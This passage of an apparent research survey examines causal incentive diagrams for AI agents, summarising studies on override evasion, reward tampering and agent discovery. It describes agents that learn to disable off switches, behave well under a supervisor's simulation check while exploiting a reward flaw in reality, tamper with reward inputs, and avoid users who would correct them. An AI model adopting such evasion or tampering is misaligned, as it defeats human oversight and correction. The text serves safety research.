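The diagram with the critic as the only agent doesn't show that the actor learns to follow the critic. This happens through training, so it belongs in the mechanism graph, as an arrow from the critic's policy to the actor's policy. A change in how actions affect the state changes the critic's policy, which then changes the actor's.

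The two-agent diagram labels the components correctly, but it doesn't resolve the safety question. Neither the actor nor the critic alone has a path to its own utility through the state or the reward. Kenton and colleagues say that researchers would need a new multi-agent definition of incentives that captures the joint influence of the actor and critic.

The coarse diagram gives the right answer because it leaves out how the system divides work among its components. In a diagram that merges the reward function into the environment, by contrast, the missing detail hides tampering. The two cases suggest drawing the environment in detail but treating components that are trained together to pursue one reward as a single agent.

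### Agents whose actions a supervisor can override

A supervisor may stop an agent from doing what its policy selects, for example by pressing an off switch. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) examines whether agents trained by reinforcement learning learn to get around such overrides. Its diagram has one decision node for the agent's whole policy and a node for the override rule, with an information link from the rule to the policy. The policy and the rule both affect the actions the agent carries out.

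They distinguish two incentives an agent may have to defeat the supervisor, and their diagram admits both. An agent with an adversarial state incentive steers towards situations where overrides constrain it less, perhaps by disabling the off switch. An agent with an adversarial policy incentive chooses a policy that doesn't trigger the override, perhaps by looking harmless on inspection.

Kenton and colleagues later objected that the diagram shows a policy, which is the mechanism of a decision, as an ordinary variable, and that the information link could suggest that the agent observes the override when it acts. In their version, the agent observes only the current state when it makes each decision $D_t$. The decision affects the next state through a chance node $X_t$, which stands for the action after any override. The override rule is the mechanism of $X_t$, and a mechanism edge connects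 this rule to the agent's policy.

The finding that agents may adapt to overrides still holds after the correction, which clarifies when they can. An information link might lead one to expect a deployed agent to notice a new override rule and change its behaviour at once, but a mechanism edge means the policy changes only if the agent trains under the new rule.

Even the corrected diagram doesn't determine what a particular agent will learn, because that also depends on the learning algorithm. Three of the four algorithms that Langlois and Everitt compare keep an estimate $Q(s, a)$ of the long-run reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$. After each step they move the estimate towards

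$$r + \gamma\, Q(s', a'),$$

where $r$ is the reward received, $s'$ is the next state, and $\gamma$ is a discount on future rewards. They differ in which next action $a'$ they use:

- Q-learning uses the action with the highest estimate, whether or not the supervisor would allow it.
- Virtual Sarsa uses an action drawn from the agent's own policy, again ignoring the supervisor.
- Empirical Sarsa uses the action that the agent really carries out, after any override.

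The fourth algorithm, an evolution strategy, makes no such estimates. It searches for whichever policy earns the most reward in total.

In one test, the agent chooses between doing a task in simulation and doing it in reality, but 10% of the time it gets the option it didn't choose. In simulation, completing the task earns 0 and exploiting a flaw in the reward earns 1. In reality, the same actions earn 2 and 3. If the agent enters the real task, a supervisor runs its policy in simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor makes the agent abort, for a reward of −3.

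| Algorithm | Chooses | In simulation | In reality | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 |
| Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategy | Reality | Completes the task | Exploits | 2.7 |

For each algorithm, all 100 training runs reached the same policy. An honest agent that chose reality and completed the task in both places would earn 1.8. The evolution strategy did better by behaving well in simulation and exploiting the flaw in reality. Langlois and Everitt suggest that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa may be preferable despite their low scores, because they make the flaw in the reward obvious to the supervisor.

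The algorithms split the same way in two other tests. In one, a supervisor might interrupt the agent unless the agent first disabled its off switch. In the other, the agent could earn a small reward by drinking whisky, which made many of its actions random. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa ignored these changes to their actions, so they left the off switch alone but drank the whisky. Empirical Sarsa and the evolution strategy took account of the changes, so they avoided the whisky but disabled the off switch.

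These agents faced the same environments and rewards, but no single incentive diagram describes them all. Langlois and Everitt use a diagram to represent the problem an algorithm solves, which may differ from the environment it trains in. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa learn the policy that would be best without overrides, so in their diagram the override rule has no effect on actions. Only the evolution strategy fits the full diagram, which includes both adversarial incentives. Empirical Sarsa accounts for later overrides but not for an override of its current action, so it has the state incentive but not the policy incentive.

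Their proofs for Q-learning and both versions of Sarsa cover agents that store a separate estimate for every state and action and try each combination infinitely often. A large neural network does neither, so knowing which algorithm trained it is weaker evidence about its diagram.

An agent's incentives can also depend on details of the code that are easy to overlook, such as which action is recorded. If the engineers record the action the agent selected instead of the one it carried out, Q-learning treats the effects of whisky as part of the environment and learns to avoid the whisky. Engineers could therefore build an agent that avoids the whisky and leaves the off switch alone if they recorded actions differently in the two cases.

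### Tampering with the reward function or its inputs

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two kinds of tampering. An agent tampers with the reward function if it improperly changes the program that computes the reward, or the feedback that trains it. An agent tampers with the inputs if it leaves the program alone but feeds the program false information. For example, a self-driving car might exploit a bug in its GPS receiver so that it appears to have arrived.

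The two kinds of tampering follow different paths in the diagram:

- action → later reward function → reward
- action → way the sensors represent the world → observation → reward

If a diagram had no node for the sensors, it would show only the path through the reward function. An analyst who blocked that path might wrongly conclude that the agent had no incentive to tamper.

The paper tests remedies on a small grid containing rocks and diamonds. The user wants diamonds, but the initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. The agent can visit the user, who corrects the function, or step on tiles that change the function directly. An ordinary agent makes the function reward both rocks and diamonds and then collects both.

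One remedy is to have the agent evaluate future states with its current reward function, so that it gains no reward by installing a more generous one. But if the agent plans for later changes to the function, it can foresee that a corrected function would lead it to stop collecting rocks, so it avoids the user and keeps collecting them. If it instead plans as though its current function will always guide its actions, it has no reason to avoid the user and ends up collecting diamonds.

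Another approach is to prevent the agent from influencing which reward function it learns. In direct learning, the agent tries to maximise the user's intended reward function and treats feedback as evidence about it. Alternatively, the agent can optimise the reward function it would have learned under a fixed, safe policy. Each remedy works only if particular arrows are absent from the diagram.

| Remedy | Arrows that must be absent | Incentive that remains |
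|---|---|---|
| Use the current reward function and plan for changes to it | Actual reward function → state; intended function → state; later functions → reward | Preserve the current function |
| Use the current reward function and ignore changes to it | Actual reward function → state; later functions → reward | None on the reward function |
| Learn the intended function directly | User's feedback → state; intended function → state; user's feedback → reward | Make the feedback more informative |
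| Use the function that a safe policy would have led to | Actual reward function → state; intended function → state; actual function → reward | Make the actual function more informative about the one a safe policy would have led to |

The assumption that the reward function does not affect the state is an example of a decisive missing edge. An agent that ignores later changes to its reward function can still make them, but they don't affect its score. An arrow from the later reward function to the state would complete the path from the change to the score. Everitt and colleagues describe how an agent might change its reward function to convince others that it is inclined to cooperate, which might lead them to treat it better.

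They say the assumptions "point to real failure modes" and may not fully hold in many settings. Farquhar and colleagues note that work on reward tampering often assumes that the reward function doesn't directly affect the rest of the state, but their own general diagram includes an arrow for that effect. Engineers can make the assumption more plausible by keeping the reward function secret from outsiders. But the people who maintain it still see it, and their reactions to a change could affect the agent's environment.

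The remaining incentives can also cause trouble. An agent that wants more informative feedback may ask the user sensible questions, but Everitt and colleagues warn that it might also interrogate the user by force. Direct learning also depends on designers correctly specifying how feedback relates to what the user wants. If they get this wrong, the agent may misread or ignore corrections.

None of these remedies by itself prevents tampering with inputs. In a second version of the grid, the agent can stick pictures of diamonds on its camera. The current reward function would still reward those pictures, because the agent has not changed the function.

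To address this problem, Everitt and colleagues consider basing the reward on the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its latest observation. An agent that knows it put the pictures there need not believe that they are diamonds. The remedy assumes that neither the agent's beliefs nor the predictive model that forms them directly affects the state. If the reward function also stays fixed and the agent ignores later changes to the predictive model, the agent has no incentive to influence that model. But the reward function must still interpret the beliefs correctly, or the agent could get reward by forming beliefs that the function misinterprets.

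The other proposal bases the reward on the agent's full history of actions and observations. It instead assumes that some deterministic policy reliably does the task. A reward function could then reward the agent only while its history matched that policy. Everitt and colleagues concede that this may be impractical, since anyone who could write such a function could usually program the policy directly. The proposal also can't prevent tampering with the reward function, because the original function cannot penalise the agent once another function has replaced it.

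The learning algorithm may determine which remedy a system effectively has. Everitt and colleagues suggest that Q-learning may naturally ignore later changes to its reward function, while some versions of Sarsa may plan for them. If so, engineers could give two agents the same reward function and find that only one resists correction.

### When to trust the path test

Kenton and colleagues conclude from the recommender example that analysts can trust the path test only if no non-decision mechanism depends on another mechanism. Many physical processes meet this condition. For example, altitude affects temperature by the same physical law in every country, however mountainous it is. Statisticians and machine learning researchers often assume this kind of independence, and Kenton and colleagues think the assumption is often reasonable.

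A component trained on data fails the condition because how it works depends on whatever produced the data. The click predictor therefore fails, just as an actor labelled as a chance node does. The supervisor in the simulation test probably fails too, since whether it intervenes depends on the agent's policy and not only on the action the agent selects.

A diagram drawn from a system's design is also likely to fail when the reward model learns from human ratings. Suppose raters tend to give higher scores to answers that flatter them. A reward model fitted to their ratings will also score flattering answers higher, and an agent trained on it will learn to flatter people. If the engineers freeze the reward model before they train the agent, the diagram has no path from the agent's answers through a rater's feelings to the reward. Yet the agent's policy depends on how flattery affects raters,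 just as the recommender's policy depended on how political posts affected users.

An ordinary incentive diagram has no nodes for mechanisms, so an analyst can't check the condition by looking at the diagram. The analyst has to ask where each component came from and what would change it, or run experiments that alter one mechanism at a time. If the condition fails, drawing the mechanism edges will at least show which findings are in doubt. Kenton and colleagues leave open whether a version of the path test could work when mechanisms depend on each other.

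## How often experts agree on a causal graph

Specialists have criticized each other's incentive diagrams of recommenders, games and actor-critic systems, but no published study appears to have measured how often people who independently diagram the same system draw the same diagram. The nearest evidence comes from medicine, economics and similar fields, where people draw causal graphs of illnesses, prices or events in the news. Those graphs have no decision or utility nodes, so how often people agree on them is only a rough guide to how often they would agree on incentive diagrams.

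### Agreement on links and on whole graphs

When US prices were rising fast in 2021 and 2022, Andre, Haaland and colleagues asked thousands of households and 111 academic economists to explain why in their own words (*Narratives about the Macroeconomy*, 2026). Research assistants then turned the answers into causal graphs. For example, if someone blamed the pandemic for a shortage of workers that pushed up prices, the graph would be pandemic → labour shortage → inflation.

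The coders had economics training, used a fixed list of factors, and discussed practice answers beforehand. Two of them coded each answer independently. If one coder included a factor, the other did 88% of the time. If one drew a link between two factors, the other drew it 77% of the time. They agreed more often on coarser questions, such as whether an answer mentioned any demand-side cause (94%).

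*Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (Ambuehl, Bhui and Thysen, 2026) reports that the coders' whole graphs matched only 51% of the time. When one coder's graph contained at least one indirect effect, the other coder drew the same graph 21% of the time. Some of that drop must come from size, because a graph with an indirect effect has at least two links to disagree about. But the 21% figure is the most relevant here, because an incentive to manipulate someone is an indirect effect that runs from the agent's choice through the person to the score.

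The coders were interpreting other people's words, not judging for themselves how the economy works. Careless copying probably explains little of their disagreement, because in *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?* (2025), a second annotator who only transcribed published diagrams missed 22 of 879 edges and added five.

The economists' explanations varied too. They mentioned supply chain problems most often, but in only 58% of their answers, though leaving a factor out of a short answer doesn't mean rejecting it. The same person's answer can also change. When 384 members of the public answered the question twice, three days apart, the correlation between the factors they mentioned the first and second time was 0.63.

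Huang, Weinig and colleagues (2026), in *From Variance to Invariance*, had four economics students draw graphs of the causes that 104 news articles gave for inflation. They used Krippendorff's alpha to measure the students' agreement. Alpha is 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when it is no better than chance.

| Part of the graph compared | Any link in common | Partial similarity | Exact match |
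|---|---|---|---|
| Direct causes of inflation | 0.70 | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| Direct and indirect causes | 0.70 | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| Everything the student drew | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.13 |

The students seem to agree fairly well by the loosest standard, however much of the graph is compared, but they agree little by the strictest standard, even on direct causes. The strictest standard may understate their agreement because it counts two labels with similar meanings as completely different.

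Agreement is higher when everyone starts with the same nodes. In *iTAG* (2026), 11 annotators judged whether one given concept in a text caused another, and reached an alpha of 0.79. People who choose their own nodes may give one variable different names or split it differently. *EmpiriGraph-Psy* (2026) handles this by pairing the nodes of two graphs to make their edges match as closely as possible, then measuring agreement on the paired nodes only. This method could make two incentive diagrams look more alike than they are. If one analyst included a node for users' opinions and the other did not, the comparison would leave out the node that matters for manipulation.

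### Why agreement on links overstates agreement on conclusions

Suppose two analysts draw the recommender that maximises real clicks. The first draws all six arrows, and the second leaves out the one from influenced opinions to clicks. They agree on 83% of the arrows, but only the first finds an incentive to change users' opinions.

A path exists only if every link in it does. If one analyst draws a path with three links, and another has an independent 77% chance of drawing each, the second analyst will draw the whole path only

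$$0.77^3 \approx 0.46$$

of the time. They might still reach the same conclusion, because the second analyst's diagram could contain a different path through the same variable. Two analysts could even disagree about four of the recommender's six arrows and both find the incentive, provided they both drew posts → influenced opinions → clicks.

The 77% figure also covers only links that at least one coder drew, while a finding of "no incentive" depends on arrows that nobody drew. Ambuehl and colleagues point out that leaving out an arrow makes a stronger claim than drawing one, since an arrow only means that one variable may affect another. They are unsure whether people who draw graphs realize this.

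In experiments that Ambuehl and colleagues review, participants who should have inferred the chain $X \to Y \to Z$ often believed that $X$ also affected $Z$ directly. In an incentive diagram, the extra arrow would not change the result of the control test for $Y$ as long as the analyst kept the chain.

### Graphs without stated reasons

Two analysts who disagree about an arrow can settle the matter more easily if each has written down their reasons, but medical researchers often give none for the arrows they draw. In *Construction and Application of Directed Acyclic Graphs in Leading Medical Journals*, Deng and Du (2026) examined 72 graphs from four of the most prestigious journals. Fifty had no justification for their arrows, 11 had citations to published evidence, and 11 had a mention of evidence but no citation. The articles reported expert involvement for only 11 of the 72 graphs.

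Medical researchers use these graphs to decide which variables to adjust for when they estimate the effect of a treatment. In 39 of the 72 cases, their analysis was inconsistent with the graph. Some left out variables that they needed to adjust for according to the graph, usually because they lacked the data. Others adjusted for variables that were unnecessary according to the graph, or that weren't in it. Deng and Du did not assess how much these inconsistencies changed the results.

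An earlier review by Tennant, Murray and colleagues (2020), *Use of directed acyclic graphs (DAGs) to identify confounders*, covered a wider range of health journals. Eight of the 144 graphs came with a citation for at least one arrow, and no article reported checking its graph against the data. The median graph had 12 nodes and 29 arrows, so a reader checking one would have had to reconstruct many unexplained decisions.

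### Building a graph from published studies

One remedy is to derive the graph from existing research and record every decision. Ferguson, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *Evidence synthesis for constructing directed acyclic graphs (ESC-DAGs)*, illustrate their procedure with an imaginary study of whether parents' past drinking affects how much their adolescent children drink. The study controls for the child's sex and use of other substances. After a literature search, reviewers take each study through these steps:

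1. **Mapping.** The reviewers draw the study's conclusion as a graph, with an arrow from parents' drinking to the child's drinking. They treat each control variable as a common cause of both, and connect the control variables to each other, so that every pair of variables has a link.
2. **Translation.** They test each arrow in both directions. They ask whether the cause comes before the effect, whether the link is plausible, and whether a theory supports it. Then they imagine setting the cause to different values for everyone and ask whether the outcome would differ. They can keep, reverse or delete the arrow, but the lack of a theory is not enough reason to delete it.
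3. **Integration.** They enter the surviving arrows in an index and combine those from all the studies into one graph. If this brings together variables that no single study had considered, they test the new pairs too. They may also merge nodes that represent similar things.

In the example, a child's substance use can't have caused the parents' earlier drinking, so the reviewers reverse that arrow. They also delete the arrow from the child's sex to the parents' drinking.

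The reviewers keep a log of their decisions throughout and publish it with the graph. For the recommender scored on predicted clicks, they might record that they drew no arrow from influenced opinions to predicted clicks because the engineers froze the predictor before launch. A colleague who knew that the company retrained the predictor every week could challenge that entry. Merging nodes would need particular care because a merged node can hide the path that represents tampering.

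Ferguson and colleagues describe the log as a way to make subjective judgements transparent, not objective. Two teams could follow the same steps and still disagree about what is plausible. A scoping review, *How to develop causal directed acyclic graphs for observational health research*, warns that the original researchers may have chosen their variables without thinking about causes, and that the procedure quickly becomes infeasible when the literature is large. For a new AI system, the more likely problem is that hardly any studies exist.

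### Building a graph with a group of experts

Workshops are most useful when little published evidence exists, according to Rodrigues, Kreif and colleagues (2022), in *Reflection on modern methods*. They ran one about a service that lets patients in England consult their doctor's practice in writing online. The 20 participants included patients, health workers, researchers, health service commissioners and company representatives. The process had four phases:

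1. **Brainstorming.** Three mixed groups each listed the outcomes they expected and the factors that determine who uses the service, and began drawing arrows.
2. **Refinement.** Each group concentrated on one outcome. The plan was to start with every variable connected, ask which arrows the group could remove, and ask how confident they were about each removal.
3. **Exposition.** The research team showed participants graphs it had built from the literature, partly using Ferguson and colleagues' method, and asked for corrections.
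4. **Reconciliation.** The team combined features of all the graphs and sent the result back to the participants.

For the effect on hospital use, the final graph contained 15 confounders, or common causes of using the service and using hospitals. The experts and the research team had both named seven of them. Only the research team had named another six, and only the experts had named the last two, patients' level of English and digital literacy.

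The team kept all 15. Keeping every proposed arrow would also be a cautious rule for the control test, but not for response incentives, because an extra information link can hide them.

The workshop lasted two and a half hours, which was too short for the full procedure. The groups spent the refinement phase looking for confounders instead of going through the arrows, so the research team had to add some of the missing arrows afterwards. Participants saw the literature-based graphs only by email.

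Asking people about arrows one at a time is slow, but it may reveal more than asking them to draw the graph. Ambuehl and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants observed three variables for 100 rounds, then estimated numerically how the variables affected each other and drew a graph. The estimates predicted participants' choices well, but the drawings predicted neither the choices nor the estimates.

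In a more recent project, *Central venous catheter infections*, researchers interviewed clinicians from Australia, Japan and France individually for about 45 minutes each before holding a workshop. This order lets people state their views before they hear the rest of the group. But the researchers had already drafted the graph, and a draft may steer experts towards the assumptions of the people who drew it.

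### Pooling many judges

With enough judges, individual mistakes may cancel out. Lin, Wei and colleagues asked 20 people about pairs of variables in a standard eight-node graph of lung disease (*Causal Discovery Should Embrace the Wisdom of the Crowd*, 2026). Only some participants were consistently confident, and some questions produced far more disagreement than others.

They then simulated five experts, one good, three moderate and one poor, who compared pairs of variables in graphs of 37 and 100 nodes. Simply averaging the answers recovered much of the correct causal order, though the larger graph needed more comparisons. In the smaller graph, weighting the more accurate experts more heavily worked better. But a causal order shows only which variables come earlier, not which arrows exist, so it can't rule out an incentive on any variable that falls between the decision and the utility.

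*Causal Preference Elicitation* (2026) proposes treating each expert's answer about an edge as noisy evidence. The method starts with probabilities for the possible graphs, updates them after each answer, and uses them to choose the next question. An expert's mistake therefore shifts the probabilities without permanently adding or removing an edge.

Pooling works much less well if the judges make the same mistakes. Suppose 11 people each judge whether an arrow exists, and each is right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is right about 99% of the time. Now suppose they all get the same 10% of the arrows wrong, but each is still right 80% of the time overall. The majority is then right only about 90% of the time, and adding more judges won't raise that. They will also agree unanimously about that 10%, so high agreement doesn't prove that they are right.

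Lin and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to tell a true causal link from a popular false belief. They suggest repeating questions, asking what would happen if someone intervened, and giving less weight to judges whose answers are inconsistent. These checks can catch a confused judge, but they may miss a false belief that many judges share, because their answers can still be consistent.

### Language models as judges

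Language models can answer many more questions about edges than a panel of experts would be willing to. The method in *Dynamic Expert-Guided Model-Averaging for Causal Discovery* (Tench and Demeester, 2026) consults an expert, either a human or a language model, only in doubtful cases. Eight algorithms first infer graphs from data. If most of them find a link between two variables, the method adds it. If a sizeable minority do, the expert can reject it. When the algorithms disagree about an arrow's direction, the expert chooses it.

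They separate the two questions because earlier research found that language models were quite good at judging the direction of a causal link but could struggle to tell a causal link from a mere correlation. That research, from 2023 and 2024, tested much weaker models than those available now.

Tench and Demeester tested the method on seven known graphs with 8 to 109 nodes, using a simulated expert that gave wrong answers at a set rate. With clean data, the method's F1 score, which penalizes both missing and surplus edges, was significantly better than each individual algorithm's in 69% to 96% of the settings. It improved more consistently at finding true edges than at avoiding false ones, which is better for the control test than the reverse. But the method beat one that used no expert only when the simulated expert did better than guessing.

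With this method, the expert never reviews a link that few or none of the algorithms found. This avoids adding spurious links, but the expert also can't restore a real link that the algorithms missed. An incentive diagram built this way could therefore lack the arrow that would reveal manipulation.

In *Causal Graph based Event Reasoning using Semantic Relation Experts* (2025), language models with different specialities, such as the timing of events or their preconditions, debated which events caused which. All became more accurate, but some were influenced more than others. Agreement between models is therefore weaker evidence after a debate than before it.

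Lin and colleagues recommend using language models to supplement human judges without dominating them, because the models can produce false links or treat association as causation. They also suggest consulting models as a check when a crowd may share a misconception. This check is limited because models learn largely from human writing. If most writing about social media exaggerates how easily posts change opinions, a model may include the same unwarranted arrow as the crowd.

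## Finding the diagram by intervening on the system

Experiments can show whether an arrow belongs in the diagram, which experts and language models can only guess. If engineers change one part of a system and a second part responds while they hold all the others fixed, the first part affects the second. *Discovering Agents*, by Kenton and colleagues, extends this idea from arrows to nodes. It describes experiments that would show which variables are decisions, which are utilities, and which of them belong to the same agent.

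Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would charge something else if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe would not grow if the pipe were wider, so it isn't an agent, however well it stops the water. They use this example to criticise definitions that consider only what a system actually does, under which the rock could count as an agent.

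### Leave-one-out discovery

The experimenter starts with a list of variables and their mechanisms. In the mouse example, the variables are the mouse's choice $D$, its position $X$, and whether it gets the cheese, $U$. Their mechanisms are the mouse's policy, the iciness of the floor, and the probability that the cheese is in each location.

If the mouse plays many rounds, the experimenter changes an ordinary variable by intervening in a single round after the mouse has finished learning. Changing a mechanism requires making the same change in every round and giving the mouse time to adapt. The experimenter measures the mouse's policy by watching many rounds after its behaviour has settled.

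The search for arrows, called leave-one-out causal discovery, tests each ordered pair of variables, mechanisms included:

1. Pick a possible cause $W$ and a possible effect $V$.
2. Fix all the other variables, $Y$, at some combination of values $y$.
3. Set $W$ to one value and then to another, and compare how $V$ behaves.
4. If $V$ behaves differently, draw an arrow from $W$ to $V$. If not, try another combination, and leave the arrow out only when none remain.

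Let $P_{y,w}(V)$ be the distribution of $V$ when the experimenter sets $Y$ to $y$ and $W$ to $w$. There is an arrow if, for some $y$, $w$ and $w'$,

$$P_{y,w}(V) \neq P_{y,w'}(V).$$

Fixing the other variables rules out indirect effects. The search also works when mechanisms affect each other in a cycle, such as when two players keep adapting to each other.

Going right wins the mouse the cheese 70% of the time, either because it moves as intended and the cheese is on the right or because it slips and the cheese is on the left:

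$$0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.70.$$

The experimenter can change the ice or the cheese and see whether the mouse switches.

| Probability of going where it intends | Probability that the cheese is on the right | Success rate going right | Success rate going left | Informed mouse goes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 70% | 30% | Right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 30% | 70% | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 30% | 70% | Left |

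Both changes alter the mouse's policy, so mechanism edges run to the policy from the ice and from the odds of where the cheese is. But if the mouse slipped half the time, it would get the cheese half the time whichever way it went, and moving the cheese would not change its policy. An experimenter who tested only that level of slipperiness would miss the edge from the cheese odds to the policy, so the search has to try every combination of settings.

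### Telling ends from means

The mouse responds to both the ice and the cheese, but the ice matters to it only because of the cheese. To detect this difference, Kenton and colleagues look for terminal edges, which come from things an agent values for their own sake. A mechanism edge from $W$ to $V$ is terminal if it passes two tests:

- The experimenter makes everything that $W$ directly affects ignore $W$. The mechanism of $V$ must still respond to changes in the mechanism of $W$.
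- The experimenter instead makes everything that $V$ directly affects ignore $V$. The mechanism of $V$ must now stop responding.

To apply the first test to the edge from the ice, we give the mouse cheese half the time, wherever it ends up. The mouse then has no reason to care about the ice, so the edge fails the test.

The edge from the cheese passes the first test automatically, because getting the cheese affects nothing else in the model. For the second test, the experimenter puts the mouse on the right-hand square in every round, whatever it chooses. Moving the cheese still changes how often the mouse eats, but no longer gives it a reason to choose differently. The mouse stops changing its choice when the cheese moves, so the edge passes this test too and is terminal.

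A variable is a decision if a terminal edge enters its mechanism, and a utility if a terminal edge leaves its mechanism. All other variables are chance nodes. Decisions and utilities connected by terminal edges, either directly or through other decisions and utilities, belong to the same agent. The mouse's choice is therefore a decision, getting the cheese is the mouse's utility, and the mouse's position is a chance node on the path between them.

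The second test also stops the method from labelling every learned component a decision. The click predictor fitted to whole sessions would change if users reacted differently to posts, even if nothing used its predictions. No terminal edge enters its mechanism, so the method does not count it as an agent.

### Five assumptions and two failures

Kenton and colleagues prove that their method finds the correct diagram under five assumptions:

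1. Every decision can affect a utility of the agent that makes it, and no two agents share a utility. One agent's decisions also can't fall into unrelated groups with separate utilities, because those would look like separate agents.
2. Agents know about every change to a mechanism and choose the best policy for every situation, taking other agents' policies as given.
3. An agent with several equally good policies always picks the same one.
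4. Only decisions have terminal edges entering their mechanisms.
5. The experimenter can make any variable depend on its direct causes in any way.

The third assumption matters when the experimenter always puts the mouse on the right-hand square. Both choices are then equally good, so a mouse that happened to switch when the cheese moved would seem to be responding to the cheese.

The second condition is hard to satisfy with a learned system. If a training run fails to find the new best policy, the experimenter sees no response and leaves out a mechanism edge. The method could then label a real decision as a chance node. The same mistake hid an incentive in the dispute over actors and critics.

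Finding a decision does not require all five assumptions. The experimenter must include the decision's utility, or a variable on the path to it, and make changes that alter the best policy and that the agent can respond to. Under these weaker conditions, the method may also label some other variables as decisions.

Kenton and colleagues describe two kinds of system that violate the first assumption. In one, a person and a robot take turns acting, and both want to satisfy the person's preferences. The robot can see what the person does but not the preferences. The method finds the right arrows but assigns all the decisions to one agent because the two share a utility. An analyst who used that diagram would treat the person's choices as the agent's own and might never ask whether the robot could manipulate them.

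The merger can also lead to wrong predictions. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) gives an example in which two agents each choose 0 or 1. Both receive 1 if they both choose 0, 2 if they both choose 1, and nothing if they differ. If both are choosing 0, neither gains by switching alone, so they can get stuck there. A single agent making both choices would always pick 1 for both. However, if each agent chooses expecting the other to adapt, which Jørgensen and colleagues call first-mover rationality, both choose 1 and an analyst can treat them as one agent.

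Kenton and colleagues suggest that a condition called sufficient recall might distinguish between agents that share a utility. It requires that the policies for one agent's decisions not depend on each other in a circle. They leave this idea for future work.

In the other failure, an agent's decision affects someone else's utility but not its own. Suppose a restaurant decides how well to cook tonight, and a customer decides whether to book without having tasted the food. The cooking affects the customer's enjoyment, and the booking affects the restaurant's income. If cooking well costs nothing extra, it doesn't affect tonight's income, so the method labels both the cooking and the income as chance nodes.

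The restaurant can still benefit from a policy of cooking well if customers know about the policy when they book. The same would be true of a recommender scored only on today's visits, because users decide whether to open the app before they see today's posts, but they know what it usually shows. The second assumption rules out such strategies by having each agent take the others' policies as given. An agent with first-mover rationality could use such strategies, but Kenton and colleagues leave open which agents learn to do so.

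### Why many of these tests require retraining

Whether a system counts as an agent depends on whether the experimenter includes the process that created it. If someone rewired a heater to cool the room, a thermostat already on the wall would not adapt, but its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change. The thermostat is therefore an agent on this definition only when it is considered together with its design process.

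In most systems trained by reinforcement learning, too, the agent is the training process, not the frozen policy, because training would have produced a different policy in a different environment. To see how the policy depends on a mechanism, the experimenter usually has to change the training environment and train again.

An experimenter can check some arrows without retraining the recommender, such as whether posts affect opinions or whether opinions affect clicks. Finding out which variable is the decision or the utility requires retraining, unless the system can adapt when told about a change, as people can. Experimenters can also sometimes change what a language model believes about its reward instead of retraining it.

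A terminal edge found by retraining is evidence about what the training process selects for, but it doesn't show that the frozen policy would pursue the same goal in an unfamiliar setting. For example, even if retraining showed that a system learned to tamper whenever tampering increased its reward, a policy trained where tampering was impossible might ignore its first opportunity to tamper.

It isn't always obvious which creation process to include. In a comment on an Alignment Forum post by Kenton and colleagues, Carey asked whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy. Everitt replied that the reflex would be different if humans had evolved in a different world, so it inherits its agency from evolution, as the thermostat does from its designers. Everitt hoped to define "proper agents", which can adapt without being rebuilt or re-evolved.

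### How the choice of variables changes the labels

The experimenter has to choose the variables before the method can label them, and a different choice can produce different labels. Kenton and colleagues illustrate this with the blueprint for a thermometer, the finished thermometer, and whether its reading is correct.

| Variables in the model | Decision | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint, thermometer, correct reading | Blueprint | Correct reading |
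| Thermometer, correct reading | Thermometer | Correct reading |
| Blueprint, thermometer | Blueprint | Thermometer |

All three are reasonable descriptions. Someone designed a blueprint to get a certain thermometer, and wanted that thermometer because it would give correct readings. If a model leaves out the real utility, the method can label whatever comes just before it as the utility.

Leaving out a variable could lead an analyst to mistake a means for an end. If the experimenter recorded only the mouse's choice and position, the edge from the ice would become terminal, and the mouse would appear to value being on the right-hand square for its own sake. Likewise, if a recommender's posts affected clicks only through users' opinions, leaving out clicks would make changing opinions look like the recommender's ultimate goal. The path test would still flag the opinions, because a path may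 end at a utility node. But the analyst might wrongly conclude that the incentive would remain if the recommender were no longer scored on clicks.

The method's result also depends on which variables the experimenter treats as ordinary and which as mechanisms. Carey objected that nothing in the method determines this division in a physical system. Everitt answered that repeated rounds provide a natural division, since an experimenter who knows the ordinary variables in each round can derive the mechanisms from how the rounds affect one another. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) raises the same objection as Carey, using the example of a mouse that sees which side the cheese is on before it moves. An experimenter can model this system with or without mechanism variables, and the method finds an agent only in the version that has them.

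Kenton and colleagues advise including in the diagram only variables and mechanisms that the experimenter knows how to measure and change. A simulator makes measuring and changing them much easier, but its designers decide how the simulated users react. If they leave out the effect of posts on opinions, no experiment in the simulator will find it.

The analyst also has to choose how detailed the diagram should be. Kenton and colleagues suggested treating an actor and its critic as one agent, and Jørgensen and colleagues prove that this works for a simple system with two possible states and two possible actions. A coarse model passes their test if every intervention it represents produces the same outcomes in the detailed model. They also show that grouping components that don't adapt can't create an agent, as long as the coarse model keeps all the information about those components' direct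 causes.

Experimenters can apply this kind of test approximately. Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five countries whose 1,000 citizens voted on how much to pollute. They changed the citizens' preferences, then predicted each country's pollution as if the country were a single agent. They also made a baseline prediction that ignored the changes.

| How each country decides | Error when treating it as one agent | Baseline error |
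|---|---|---|
| Chooses what is best for its citizens overall | 0.062 | 1.254 |
| Follows the median vote | 0.142 | 1.248 |
| Lets a random citizen decide | 5.077 | 4.645 |

Treating a country as an agent worked well under the first two rules but was worse than the baseline under the third. Engineers could run a similar check before merging several trained components into one decision node.

### What exhaustive intervention costs

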